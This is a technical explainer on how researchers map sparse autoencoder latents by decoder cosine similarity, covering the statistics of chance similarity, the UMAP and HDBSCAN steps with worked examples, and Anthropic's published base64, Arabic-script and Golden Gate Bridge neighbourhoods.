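# Neighbourhood maps of sparse autoencoder latents in decoder space

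## What is a dictionary latent, and what makes two latents neighbours?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is called a latent, and the full set of latents an autoencoder learns is its dictionary. Dictionaries range from a few hundred latents to tens of millions, far too many to read one by one, so researchers map them by measuring how similar the latents are and placing similar ones close together. The best-known maps come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, whose researchers in 2024 explored the latents near one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers also use such maps to look for latents relevant to safety, such as those that respond to deception.

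### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. The activation is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. This space has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model still used in many experiments, and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

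The individual numbers are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. A common explanation is that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space, which need not line up with any one axis. The activation is then roughly s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …, where vᵢ is the direction of concept i and sᵢ is how strongly it is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. A good deal of evidence supports it, but it remains a hypothesis, and mapping directions depends on it.

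A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how it might do so in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to represent five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

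Adjacent arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature present at full strength produces a reading of 0.31 along its neighbour's direction even when the neighbour is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out weak readings. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of directions that are within a small tolerance of being at right angles to each other grows exponentially with n. This packing of more features than dimensions is called superposition.

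### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. The version below follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Its encoder computes how active each latent is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

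Here x is the activation, eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, and cᵢ is a learned offset. The dot product eᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ReLU turns any negative value into zero. The latent is active on an input if fᵢ(x) is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and b is a constant vector. Take a toy case with three dimensions and three latents, for bridges, ferries and recipes, whose decoder directions are (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, −1). Suppose the bridge latent has activity 2, the recipe latent has activity 1, the ferry latent is silent and b is zero. The reconstruction is then 2 × (2, 1, 2) + 1 × (2, −2, −1) = (6, 0, 3).

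Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖wᵢ‖

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of latents. The factor ‖wᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activity and stretching every decoder vector to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

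*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes two other ways to get sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every activity below a positive threshold. The decoder sum stays the same, so one can map all these dictionaries in the same way. *Gemma Scope* uses "latent" only for a direction that an autoencoder has learned, to distinguish it from the conceptual features that supposedly make up the model's own representations. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both.

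Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A map of these dictionaries cannot show the unexplained variance, which is up to 35 per cent of the total.

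### What a latent detects and what it writes

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines which activations make it active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. The two directions can differ considerably. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5 in his replication.

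The toy latents show why training might separate a latent's encoder direction from its decoder direction. The bridge and ferry decoder directions are close together. If the bridge latent also used its decoder direction for detection, an activation purely along the ferry direction would give it 89 per cent of the reading that a pure bridge activation of the same length would. Both latents would tend to fire, which would raise the sparsity penalty. An encoder direction that leans away from the ferry direction avoids this. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in three latents for base64, a scheme that writes binary data as ordinary characters. The latents' encoder directions were similar, but less so than their decoder directions. A map built on encoder directions can therefore differ from one built on decoder directions, which most published maps use.

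A human reader can't tell from either vector what the latent stands for. Researchers therefore collect texts that activate the latent and ask a language model to describe what they have in common, which gives the latent an automatic label. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples, some with strong activity, some with weak activity and some random, along with the output tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses most. Claude 2 wrote an explanation, then used it in a fresh session to predict the latent's activity on up to 60 further examples. More accurate predictions indicate a better label. Because a label is based mainly on the texts that activate a latent, while its place on the map depends on the decoder direction, the method does not guarantee that neighbouring points have related labels, and it is an empirical finding when they do.

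Steering gives a different kind of evidence. Researchers set a latent's activity by hand while the model runs and watch the output. Templeton and colleagues steered a latent that responds to errors in computer code. When they held it at three times its usual maximum while Claude 3 Sonnet read a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

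### Cosine similarity and neighbourhoods

The usual measure of closeness between two latents is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the bridge latent (2, 1, 2) and the ferry latent (1, 2, 2), the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Both vectors have length √9 = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. For the bridge latent and the recipe latent (2, −2, −1), the dot product is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so the vectors are at a right angle. Opposite directions would give a cosine similarity of −1. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change the cosine similarities. If all vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking neighbours by distance gives the same order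 as ranking them by cosine similarity.

The neighbourhood of a latent is the set of latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The latent at the centre of a search is called the starting latent. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that an advantage of this measure is that it needs only the autoencoder's weights, without running the language model or recording activations. The drawback, according to the same paper, is that high similarity means only that two latents write in similar directions, not that they are active on the same tokens or that one affects the other.

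Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a latent as an activity function paired with a decoder direction. They prove that similarity in either one places no limit on similarity in the other, even when reconstruction is perfect. Two latents could have the same decoder direction, and so a decoder similarity of 1, but never be active together because one fires only on digits and the other only on letters. Conversely, two latents' activations could rise and fall together on every token while their decoder directions are orthogonal.

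In practice, feature splitting produces cases like the digits-and-letters one. Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to base64 that encodes readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The narrower latents write similar directions, so splitting is one reason a latent has close neighbours.

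Dead latents, which are never active on a large sample of data, also affect the count. Using a sample of 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues estimated that roughly 2 per cent of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so it can appear as another latent's nearest neighbour unless the mapmaker removes it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that in some Gemma Scope dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead.

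### How close latents come by chance

In thousands of dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.3 is far larger than we would expect between random directions. If we rotate the axes so that a fixed unit vector lies along the first one, its cosine similarity to a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all follow the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. By symmetry the similarity has mean 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

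Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In high dimensions, this density becomes a narrow bell curve around 90 degrees.

A neighbourhood search picks the closest latent among many, so its similarity should be compared with that of the closest of many random vectors. Under a bell curve, the share of random vectors with a similarity above c is roughly e^(−dc²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. Among N random vectors, about one exceeds c when N × e^(−dc²/2) = 1, which gives c = √(2 ln N / d). For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, c is about 0.08. The closest pair anywhere in the collection has a somewhat higher similarity, about 0.11 by a formula from Cai and colleagues, because a million vectors form about 500 billion pairs.

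The table applies both formulas to dictionaries of several sizes: Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, a large one for GPT-2 Small, one from Gemma Scope, and an example with round numbers for a larger model. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so an exact figure for its maps cannot be calculated.

| Model | Dimensions (d) | Latents (N) | Standard deviation | Closest of N by chance |
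|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 512 | 4,096 | 0.044 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 98,304 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 262,144 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Larger model (illustration) | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

These figures are lower bounds, because the directions in real dictionaries are not evenly spread. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) compares the decoder directions of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a perfectly round cloud of points and finds that they spread more widely along some axes than others. This unevenness raises similarities overall. If the directions in a 4,096-dimensional space lay mostly within 400 of those dimensions, the standard deviation for unrelated pairs would be 0.05 instead of 0.016. Michaud and colleagues also found that nearest-neighbour similarities in Gemma Scope dictionaries are well above those of random vectors, though few are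 extremely high.

A pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 0.3 can be nineteen standard deviations above chance and still be ordinary for its dictionary. Exceeding the chance baseline rules out a random scatter of directions, but it does not establish that the two latents have related meanings. To judge whether they are unusually close, it is better to compare them with other pairs in the same dictionary. No single cut-off works everywhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) matched latents between dictionaries of different sizes, and after exploring the data they chose a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

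### List, graph and picture

A "map" can mean a ranked list of neighbours, a graph or a two-dimensional picture. A ranked list, the simplest of these, sorts every other latent in the dictionary by its cosine similarity to the starting latent. The similarities are exact, and the only choice is where to cut off the list. But the list only gives each neighbour's similarity to the starting latent, so it doesn't show whether the neighbours at ranks 3 and 4 are close to each other or lie on opposite sides of the starting latent.

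A nearest-neighbour graph adds those relations by linking every latent to its k closest latents. The links need not be mutual, because an isolated latent's nearest neighbour may have dozens of other latents closer to it. Leask and colleagues built a variant that links two latents whenever their similarity passes the threshold, so a latent with no close counterpart has no links. Neither kind of graph assigns positions to the latents, so anyone who draws one has to choose where the points go, and the same links can produce very different drawings.

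A flat picture gives every latent a position on the page. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, show 16,384 Gemma Scope latents this way, using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbours in the original space close together in the plane. The resulting layout is easy to browse and shows thousands of latents at a glance, but it cannot preserve all the similarities between latents at once. For example, four latents at right angles to one another are all the same distance apart, which is impossible for four points on a flat page.

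## How is a map of a dictionary made?

A map is made from the decoder matrix, which has one column for each latent. Mapmakers usually remove the dead latents, scale the remaining columns to the same length, find each latent's nearest neighbours and turn them into weighted links. They then lay out the points, group them into clusters and name the clusters. Anyone who only wants a ranked list of neighbours can stop after finding them. Drawing the map requires more choices, mostly about UMAP, the algorithm that produces the layout, and HDBSCAN, the algorithm that finds the clusters.

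### Removing latents that never fire

About 65 per cent of latents in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so an unfiltered map would consist mostly of dead latents. That dictionary is eight times the size of their middle-sized one but has only about four times as many live latents (11.7 million against 2.7 million).

The positions of the dead latents would mean little. Training adjusts a latent's decoder direction only on inputs where the latent is active, because the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction on other inputs. Once a latent permanently stops activating, its direction stays wherever it was at that point.

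Filtering out dead latents still leaves some bad ones. In many of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that fire extremely rarely, in one case on about one token in 10 million. They could interpret almost none of them and concluded that the group was probably an artefact of training. A latent that fires this rarely has a 63 per cent chance of firing at least once in 10 million tokens, so most of the group would pass Templeton and colleagues' test for dead latents. When firing rates alone didn't separate these latents from the others, Bricken and colleagues also used each latent's encoder offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

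Neel Nanda's replication of their work had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had almost the same encoder direction but quite different decoder directions. A map of encoder directions would group them in one spot, while a map of decoder directions would scatter them among the useful latents, where they are harder to notice.

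Mapmakers sometimes remove latents for other reasons. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presents an interactive map that Goodfire, an interpretability company, made in 2024 for a large open model from Meta. Goodfire had removed about 3.5 per cent of the latents, a figure that combines dead latents with those it judged harmful, such as latents for graphic descriptions of crime. For a smaller Llama model, the share was about 30 per cent. A search of such a map for dangerous content will therefore miss the latents that the publisher removed.

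### Putting the columns on one scale and finding neighbours

The decoder columns of two latents can point in the same direction but differ in length, and a map of directions should not depend on length. Bricken and colleagues kept every column at length 1 during training, while Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and divided each column by its length afterwards.

Layout software works with distances, so mapmakers convert each cosine similarity into a cosine distance by subtracting it from 1. The distance is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. Cosine distance ignores length, so scaling the columns doesn't affect it. But UMAP uses ordinary straight-line distance by default, according to its *API Guide*, and that distance depends on the lengths of unscaled columns as well as their directions.

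The choice of distance measure affects how one reads a map. On Goodfire's map, latents for special formatting tokens form small islands away from the main mass. Goodfire offers two explanations, one of which is that these tokens have very large activations, so their latents may also have large magnitudes and end up far from other points. This explanation works only if the distance measure accounts for the length of the vectors, and cosine distance ignores length.

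Finding the neighbours of a single latent takes one dot product for every other latent, which is quick even with millions of them. A full map needs the neighbours of every latent, and comparing all pairs among 11.7 million live latents would take about 69 trillion dot products. UMAP therefore uses an approximate search called nearest-neighbour descent, which starts with rough guesses and improves them by checking the neighbours of each point's current neighbours. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), the paper that introduced the method, gives the search's empirical running time as roughly proportional to N^1.14, where N is the number of points. At that rate, doubling the dictionary multiplies the work by about 2.2, compared with 4 for an exhaustive search. The approximate search can miss true neighbours, which McInnes and colleagues accept because any layout in a few dimensions introduces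 errors of its own. That reason doesn't apply to a ranked list of one latent's neighbours, which an exact search can produce quickly.

### Turning distances into link weights

UMAP now has k neighbours for each latent and gives each of them a weight between 0 and 1. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance from latent i to its neighbour j, and ρᵢ for the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The weight is

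pᵢⱼ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, because its distance is ρᵢ. The other weights fall off with distance, and σᵢ sets how fast. UMAP searches for the σᵢ that makes the k weights add up to a fixed total:

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = log₂ k

McInnes and colleagues chose log₂ k because it worked well in experiments.

In this example, k = 3, so the weights must add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The table compares a latent A, which has close neighbours, with a latent B, whose neighbours are all fairly far away.

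| | Cosine similarities | Cosine distances | ρ | σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| Latent B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |

For latent A, the excess distances beyond the nearest neighbour are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If x is the weight of the middle neighbour, the farthest one has weight x², because its excess is twice as large. So 1 + x + x² = 1.58, which gives x = 0.41 and x² = 0.17. For latent B, the excess distances are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so σ is half as large and the weights are the same. UMAP's later steps use only these weights, which don't record that A's nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 and B's only 0.3.

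UMAP rescales distances this way because it assumes that the points are spread evenly over a curved surface. Under that assumption, apparent differences in density come from variation in the distance measure, and σᵢ corrects for them by giving each point its own distance scale. Subtracting ρᵢ reflects a second assumption, that no point on the surface is isolated from the rest. Neither assumption is obviously right for a dictionary. Feature splitting produces tight clusters of latents, which make some regions denser than others, and a latent for a rare and unusual concept may have no close neighbours.

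The published software differs slightly from the formula. *Source code for umap.umap_* (McInnes) counts each point as its own first neighbour but leaves it out of the sum. A setting of 15 neighbours therefore means 14 others, whose weights add up to log₂ 15. Latent A would need a setting of 4 to have three real neighbours, and their weights would be 1, 0.62 and 0.38. Latent B would still get the same weights.

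The weights so far run in one direction, and i may count j among its neighbours when j does not count i. UMAP combines the two directions into a single weight:

mᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ − pᵢⱼ pⱼᵢ

If we treat the two weights as independent probabilities that a link exists in each direction, the combined weight is the probability that at least one link exists. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. Weights of 1 and 0 combine to 1, so an outlying latent gets a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour even when that neighbour sits in a crowd and has many closer neighbours of its own.

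A dead latent with a more or less random direction gets such a link too, even if its nearest neighbour is almost at a right angle to it. UMAP's *API Guide* gives a related warning about points that are as different as possible from all others. UMAP links these points at full strength to an arbitrary set of other points, and too many of them connect unrelated regions. The software can cut links at or above a set distance, but the default for cosine distance is 2, so it cuts only links between exactly opposite directions.

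### Laying out the points

UMAP now needs positions on the page that reproduce these weights as well as possible. For two points at a distance s on the page, it defines a similarity

qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a s^(2b))

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constants a and b come from fitting this smooth curve to a simpler target. The target equals 1 up to a chosen distance, called min_dist, and beyond that it equals exp(−(s − min_dist)). With min_dist at 0.05, for example, the target similarity drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1.05.

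The loss compares the two sets of numbers over all pairs of points:

C = Σ [ mᵢⱼ ln(mᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) + (1 − mᵢⱼ) ln((1 − mᵢⱼ) / (1 − qᵢⱼ)) ]

C is a cross-entropy. The weights mᵢⱼ stay fixed while the points move, so minimising C amounts to minimising −Σ [ mᵢⱼ ln qᵢⱼ + (1 − mᵢⱼ) ln(1 − qᵢⱼ) ]. A pair with a link of weight 1 contributes −ln q, which is 0.1 if the points are close enough for q = 0.9 and 2.3 if they are so far apart that q = 0.1. A pair with no link contributes −ln(1 − q), which is 2.3 at q = 0.9 and 0.1 at q = 0.1. Minimising C therefore tends to move linked points together and unlinked points apart.

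The loss for any single pair is lowest when q equals m. If latent A's three links had combined weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and min_dist were 0.05, its neighbours would ideally lie at distances of at most 0.05, about 0.9 and about 1.8. The ideal distances for latent B would be the same. The actual positions are a compromise among all the pairs.

A map of 4,608 latents has 10.6 million pairs. Each latent has 14 neighbours, so at most about 64,500 pairs, or 0.6 per cent, are linked. Calculating the push for every unlinked pair would take far too long in a large dictionary, so UMAP uses negative sampling. It goes through the links repeatedly, and in each round it uses a link with a probability equal to its weight. Over 200 rounds, it uses a link of weight 1 200 times and a link of weight 0.41 about 82 times. Each time it uses a link, UMAP moves a point slightly towards its neighbour, then away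 from a few other points chosen at random (five by default). The steps shrink steadily to zero, so the layout settles.

The random points stand in for all the unlinked pairs. UMAP treats them as unlinked without checking, but in a dictionary of thousands of latents it rarely picks a true neighbour. The size of the push does not depend on how similar the two latents were in the original space. UMAP treats an unlinked pair with a cosine similarity of 0.3 the same as one with a similarity of −0.3, so only the links carry information about the dictionary into the layout. Drawing more random points strengthens the push relative to the pull.

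UMAP takes the points' starting positions from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link weights, rather than choosing them at random. This puts linked points near each other from the outset and makes the result more stable. UMAP still uses random draws, so two runs can differ unless the mapmaker fixes the random seed. The layout can also depend on the software version. Version 0.6.0 came out on 10 November 2026, according to pepy.tech's download-tracking page for *umap-learn*. This version keeps the old layout method by default, but McInnes has added a warning that a future release will use a different starting arrangement and optimiser, and will produce different layouts from the same data.

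### The two settings that matter most

The number of neighbours, which the software calls n_neighbors, sets the scale at which UMAP measures the dictionary's structure. Suppose a latent has two close neighbours at a cosine distance of 0.2, and the next closest latents are all at 0.7. With n_neighbors at 15, which counts the latent itself, the weights of the 14 others must add up to 3.9. The two close latents get a weight of 1 each, and the twelve distant ones share the remaining 1.9, almost half of the total. With n_neighbors at 5, there would be only two distant latents, and they would get 14 per cent of the total weight.

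By contrast, each latent in a family of a hundred can have all 14 of its neighbours within the family, so the family may have few or no links to other latents and can form a separate island on the map. McInnes and colleagues describe the choice of neighbour count as a trade-off. Low values preserve fine detail but tend to break the map into many small pieces, while high values show the large-scale arrangement but average out the detail. Very low values can also make random noise look like structure.

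The other setting, min_dist, controls how close together linked points can sit on the page, but doesn't affect the links themselves. Low values produce dense clumps, and higher values spread the points out so they are easier to tell apart. McInnes and colleagues call it an essentially aesthetic parameter. Tight clumps on a published map may therefore be partly due to a low min_dist, and maps with different values are hard to compare by eye.

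### The 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues published the first map of this kind, for a one-layer language model. Each latent's decoder column had 512 numbers, one for each neuron in the part of the model they studied. They combined dictionaries of different sizes on one map, which was possible because all the decoder columns lie in the same 512-dimensional space. A broad latent from a small dictionary could then appear among the narrower latents that replace it in a larger dictionary.

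The recipe used UMAP four times. The two pictures and the layout for clustering all had n_neighbors at 15 and the cosine metric.

| Purpose | Points | Dimensions | min_dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main picture | 512 + 4,096 latents | 2 | 0.05 |
| Larger picture | 512 + 4,096 + 16,384 latents | 2 | 0.01 |
| Clustering | 512 + 4,096 latents | 10 | 0.1 |
| Order of the list | Unclustered latents and one representative per cluster | 1 | Not given |

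The larger picture holds more than four times as many points as the main one, and its lower min_dist lets them pack more tightly. The one-dimensional UMAP was used to order the list of latents in the interface. Bricken and colleagues represented each cluster by its medoid, the member closest overall to the others, and used UMAP to place the medoids and the unclustered latents along a line. Clusters with similar directions then tend to appear near each other in the list. Apart from resetting dead latents during training, they did no filtering, and the main picture includes every latent of both dictionaries.

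### Finding clusters with HDBSCAN

A layout has no boundaries, so the mapmaker needs another algorithm to group the points. HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed, finds dense regions and leaves all other points unassigned. It does not require the number of clusters in advance. These properties suit a dictionary, where nobody knows how many groups to expect and many latents may belong to none.

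A simple way to find groups is to link points in order of distance, closest first, and watch the groups merge. However, a few stray points between two groups can join them early. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) explains how HDBSCAN avoids this. HDBSCAN first calculates each point's core distance, which is the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, with k chosen by the user. The core distance is small where points are close together and large where they are sparse. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of the original distance and their two core distances. If two latents lie 0.3 apart but one has a core distance of 0.6, and the other's is no larger, the new distance is 0.6. Points that are close together keep roughly their old distances, while stray points move farther from all the others.

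HDBSCAN merges the points by these new distances, starting with the closest pair, until they all form one group. The merges form a tree that, read from the top down, shows the whole set breaking into smaller groups as the allowed distance shrinks. Most breaks remove only one or two points from a large group. The user sets a minimum cluster size, and HDBSCAN counts a break as a split only if both parts reach that size. Otherwise the larger part continues as the same cluster and the remaining points drop out.

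It remains to choose which clusters in the tree to report, because a large cluster and the smaller ones inside it cannot all count. HDBSCAN favours clusters that last over a wide range of distances. It measures the range by λ = 1/distance, which rises as the allowed distance shrinks, and scores each cluster by its stability:

stability = Σ (λ at which a point leaves − λ at which the cluster appeared)

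with one term for each point in the cluster. Suppose four bridge latents and four ferry latents separate from the rest of the map at a distance of 0.5 and split into bridges and ferries at 0.25. For the joint cluster, λ runs from 2 to 4, so the stability is 8 × 2 = 16. If the bridge cluster falls apart at a distance of 0.2, where λ is 5, its stability is 4 × 1 = 4. If the ferry cluster holds together down to 0.125, where λ is 8, its stability is 4 × 4 = 16. The two parts score 20 together, which beats 16, so HDBSCAN reports bridges and ferries separately. Had the ferry cluster also fallen apart at 0.2, the parts would have scored 8, and HDBSCAN would have reported one cluster of eight.

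HDBSCAN makes this comparison throughout the tree, working from the smallest clusters up. It labels every point outside the chosen clusters −1, for noise, as *How HDBSCAN Works* explains. On a map of latents, "noise" means only that a latent does not belong to a dense group, and the latent may still be easy to interpret.

Bricken and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 3, while the default in HDBSCAN's *API Reference* is 5. The lower value makes sense for a small dictionary. Their map has four base64 latents, one from the smaller dictionary and three from the larger, which could not form a cluster of their own under the default. However, with a minimum of 3, three unrelated latents that happen to lie close together can also count as a cluster.

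### Why cluster in ten dimensions?

Bricken and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on a separate ten-dimensional UMAP layout rather than on the 512-dimensional decoder directions or the finished picture.

Points in the original space are thinly spread because it has many dimensions, so a method that looks for dense regions finds few of them. UMAP's *Using UMAP for Clustering* demonstrates this on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. After a simpler method had reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN grouped only 17 per cent of them, almost all correctly. After UMAP had reduced them to two dimensions, HDBSCAN grouped over 99 per cent, and the groups still matched the true digits well, with a score of 0.92 where 1 is perfect. The digits are an easy case because they form ten well-separated classes and the correct labels are known. A dictionary of latents has no known correct grouping, so grouping a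 higher share of the latents doesn't by itself show that the clusters are better.

The finished picture has too few dimensions for reliable clustering. At most three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, compared with eleven in ten dimensions. Take a latent that responds to the word "the" in physics texts, a type that Bricken and colleagues found in large numbers. It may have close neighbours among other latents for "the" and also among other latents for physics. On a page, there may not be enough room to place both families near it while also keeping each family near its other relatives. UMAP may then split a family in two or place unrelated families side by side, and clustering the picture would reproduce these mistakes. Ten dimensions give UMAP more ways to preserve all the neighbour links at once.

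Clustering before flattening also lets the reader check the picture against the clusters. If the members of one cluster appear in two separate places, the picture and the clustering are inconsistent, and the reader can use the measured similarities to find out which is right. Clusters drawn from the picture itself would always look tidy, so they couldn't reveal such errors.

Using ten dimensions does not remove UMAP's influence on the clusters. HDBSCAN looks for differences in density, and UMAP evens these out by scaling distances separately around each latent. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the main problem with clustering its output, but still answers "yes, with care" on whether to do it. UMAP can also split a single group, producing more clusters than the data contain. UMAP's clustering guide recommends more neighbours than usual, 30 in its example, to avoid clusters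 that reflect noise, and a min_dist of 0 to pack the points densely. Bricken and colleagues kept 15 neighbours and used a min_dist of 0.1, higher than in either of their pictures. Their clusters are best treated as suggestions about which latents to read together.

### Naming the clusters

HDBSCAN returns only a number for each cluster. A person or a language model then names the cluster by reading its members' automatic labels and writing a phrase that covers them. Errors can add up, since vague labels for individual latents lead to a vaguer name for the group. A language model asked for a common theme will usually supply one even if the latents have little in common. One way to check is to have the same model name both the clusters and random groups of the same size, without telling it which are which, and rate how well each name fits the individual members. If the names fit the random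 groups about as well, the clusters' names are no evidence that neighbouring latents are related.

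## What did Anthropic's maps show?

Anthropic published a map of a one-layer language model in 2023 and maps of three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. On all these maps, latents with related meanings often lie close together. Almost all the evidence comes from examples that Anthropic's researchers chose and annotated themselves, so it shows that meaningful neighbourhoods exist but not how common they are.

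### Base64 and Arabic script in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues noticed, while examining individual latents, that several often covered the same narrow subject. To see whether such latents were also close together in decoder space, they mapped the latents from their dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents together. The latents for base64 and for Arabic script each formed a tight cluster, and many other narrow contexts had clusters too.

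The Arabic latents illustrate what a family can contain. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the main Arabic latent in the middle dictionary is active. This latent often does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second latent fires there instead. When an Arabic character takes up two tokens, the main latent fires on the last token and a third latent fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues suspect that latents form a family mainly because they have similar effects on the model's predictions.

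Bricken and colleagues concluded from the map that similar latents have small angles between their decoder directions. A UMAP picture supports this only indirectly, because its links do not record how similar a latent is to its nearest neighbour. A tight cluster of base64 latents suggests that they are one another's nearest neighbours, but it does not show how small the angles between them are. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that three of the base64 latents have similar decoder directions, but give no figure. They identified the clusters on this map by eye, because they ran HDBSCAN only on the two smaller dictionaries.

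Some of the points on the maps probably mean nothing. Of the 4,096 latents in the middle dictionary, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from their other analyses but kept them on the maps, where they make up about a tenth of the points on the smaller map.

Bricken and colleagues describe only maps of the trained language model's latents. A control map would have helped to show where the clusters come from. They could have made one, because they also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of that autoencoder's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. If a map of these latents had shown equally tight clusters, the text or the training method could explain much of the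 clustering.

### Around the Golden Gate Bridge

The 2024 maps use decoder directions from dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on a different part of the network, the residual stream. This is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The maps include latents from all three dictionaries, which have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the largest dictionary. Near it are latents for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Somewhat farther away are latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California. Farther still are latents for tourist regions abroad, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. Anthropic's public summary of the paper also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden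 State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake, and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco, as neighbours.

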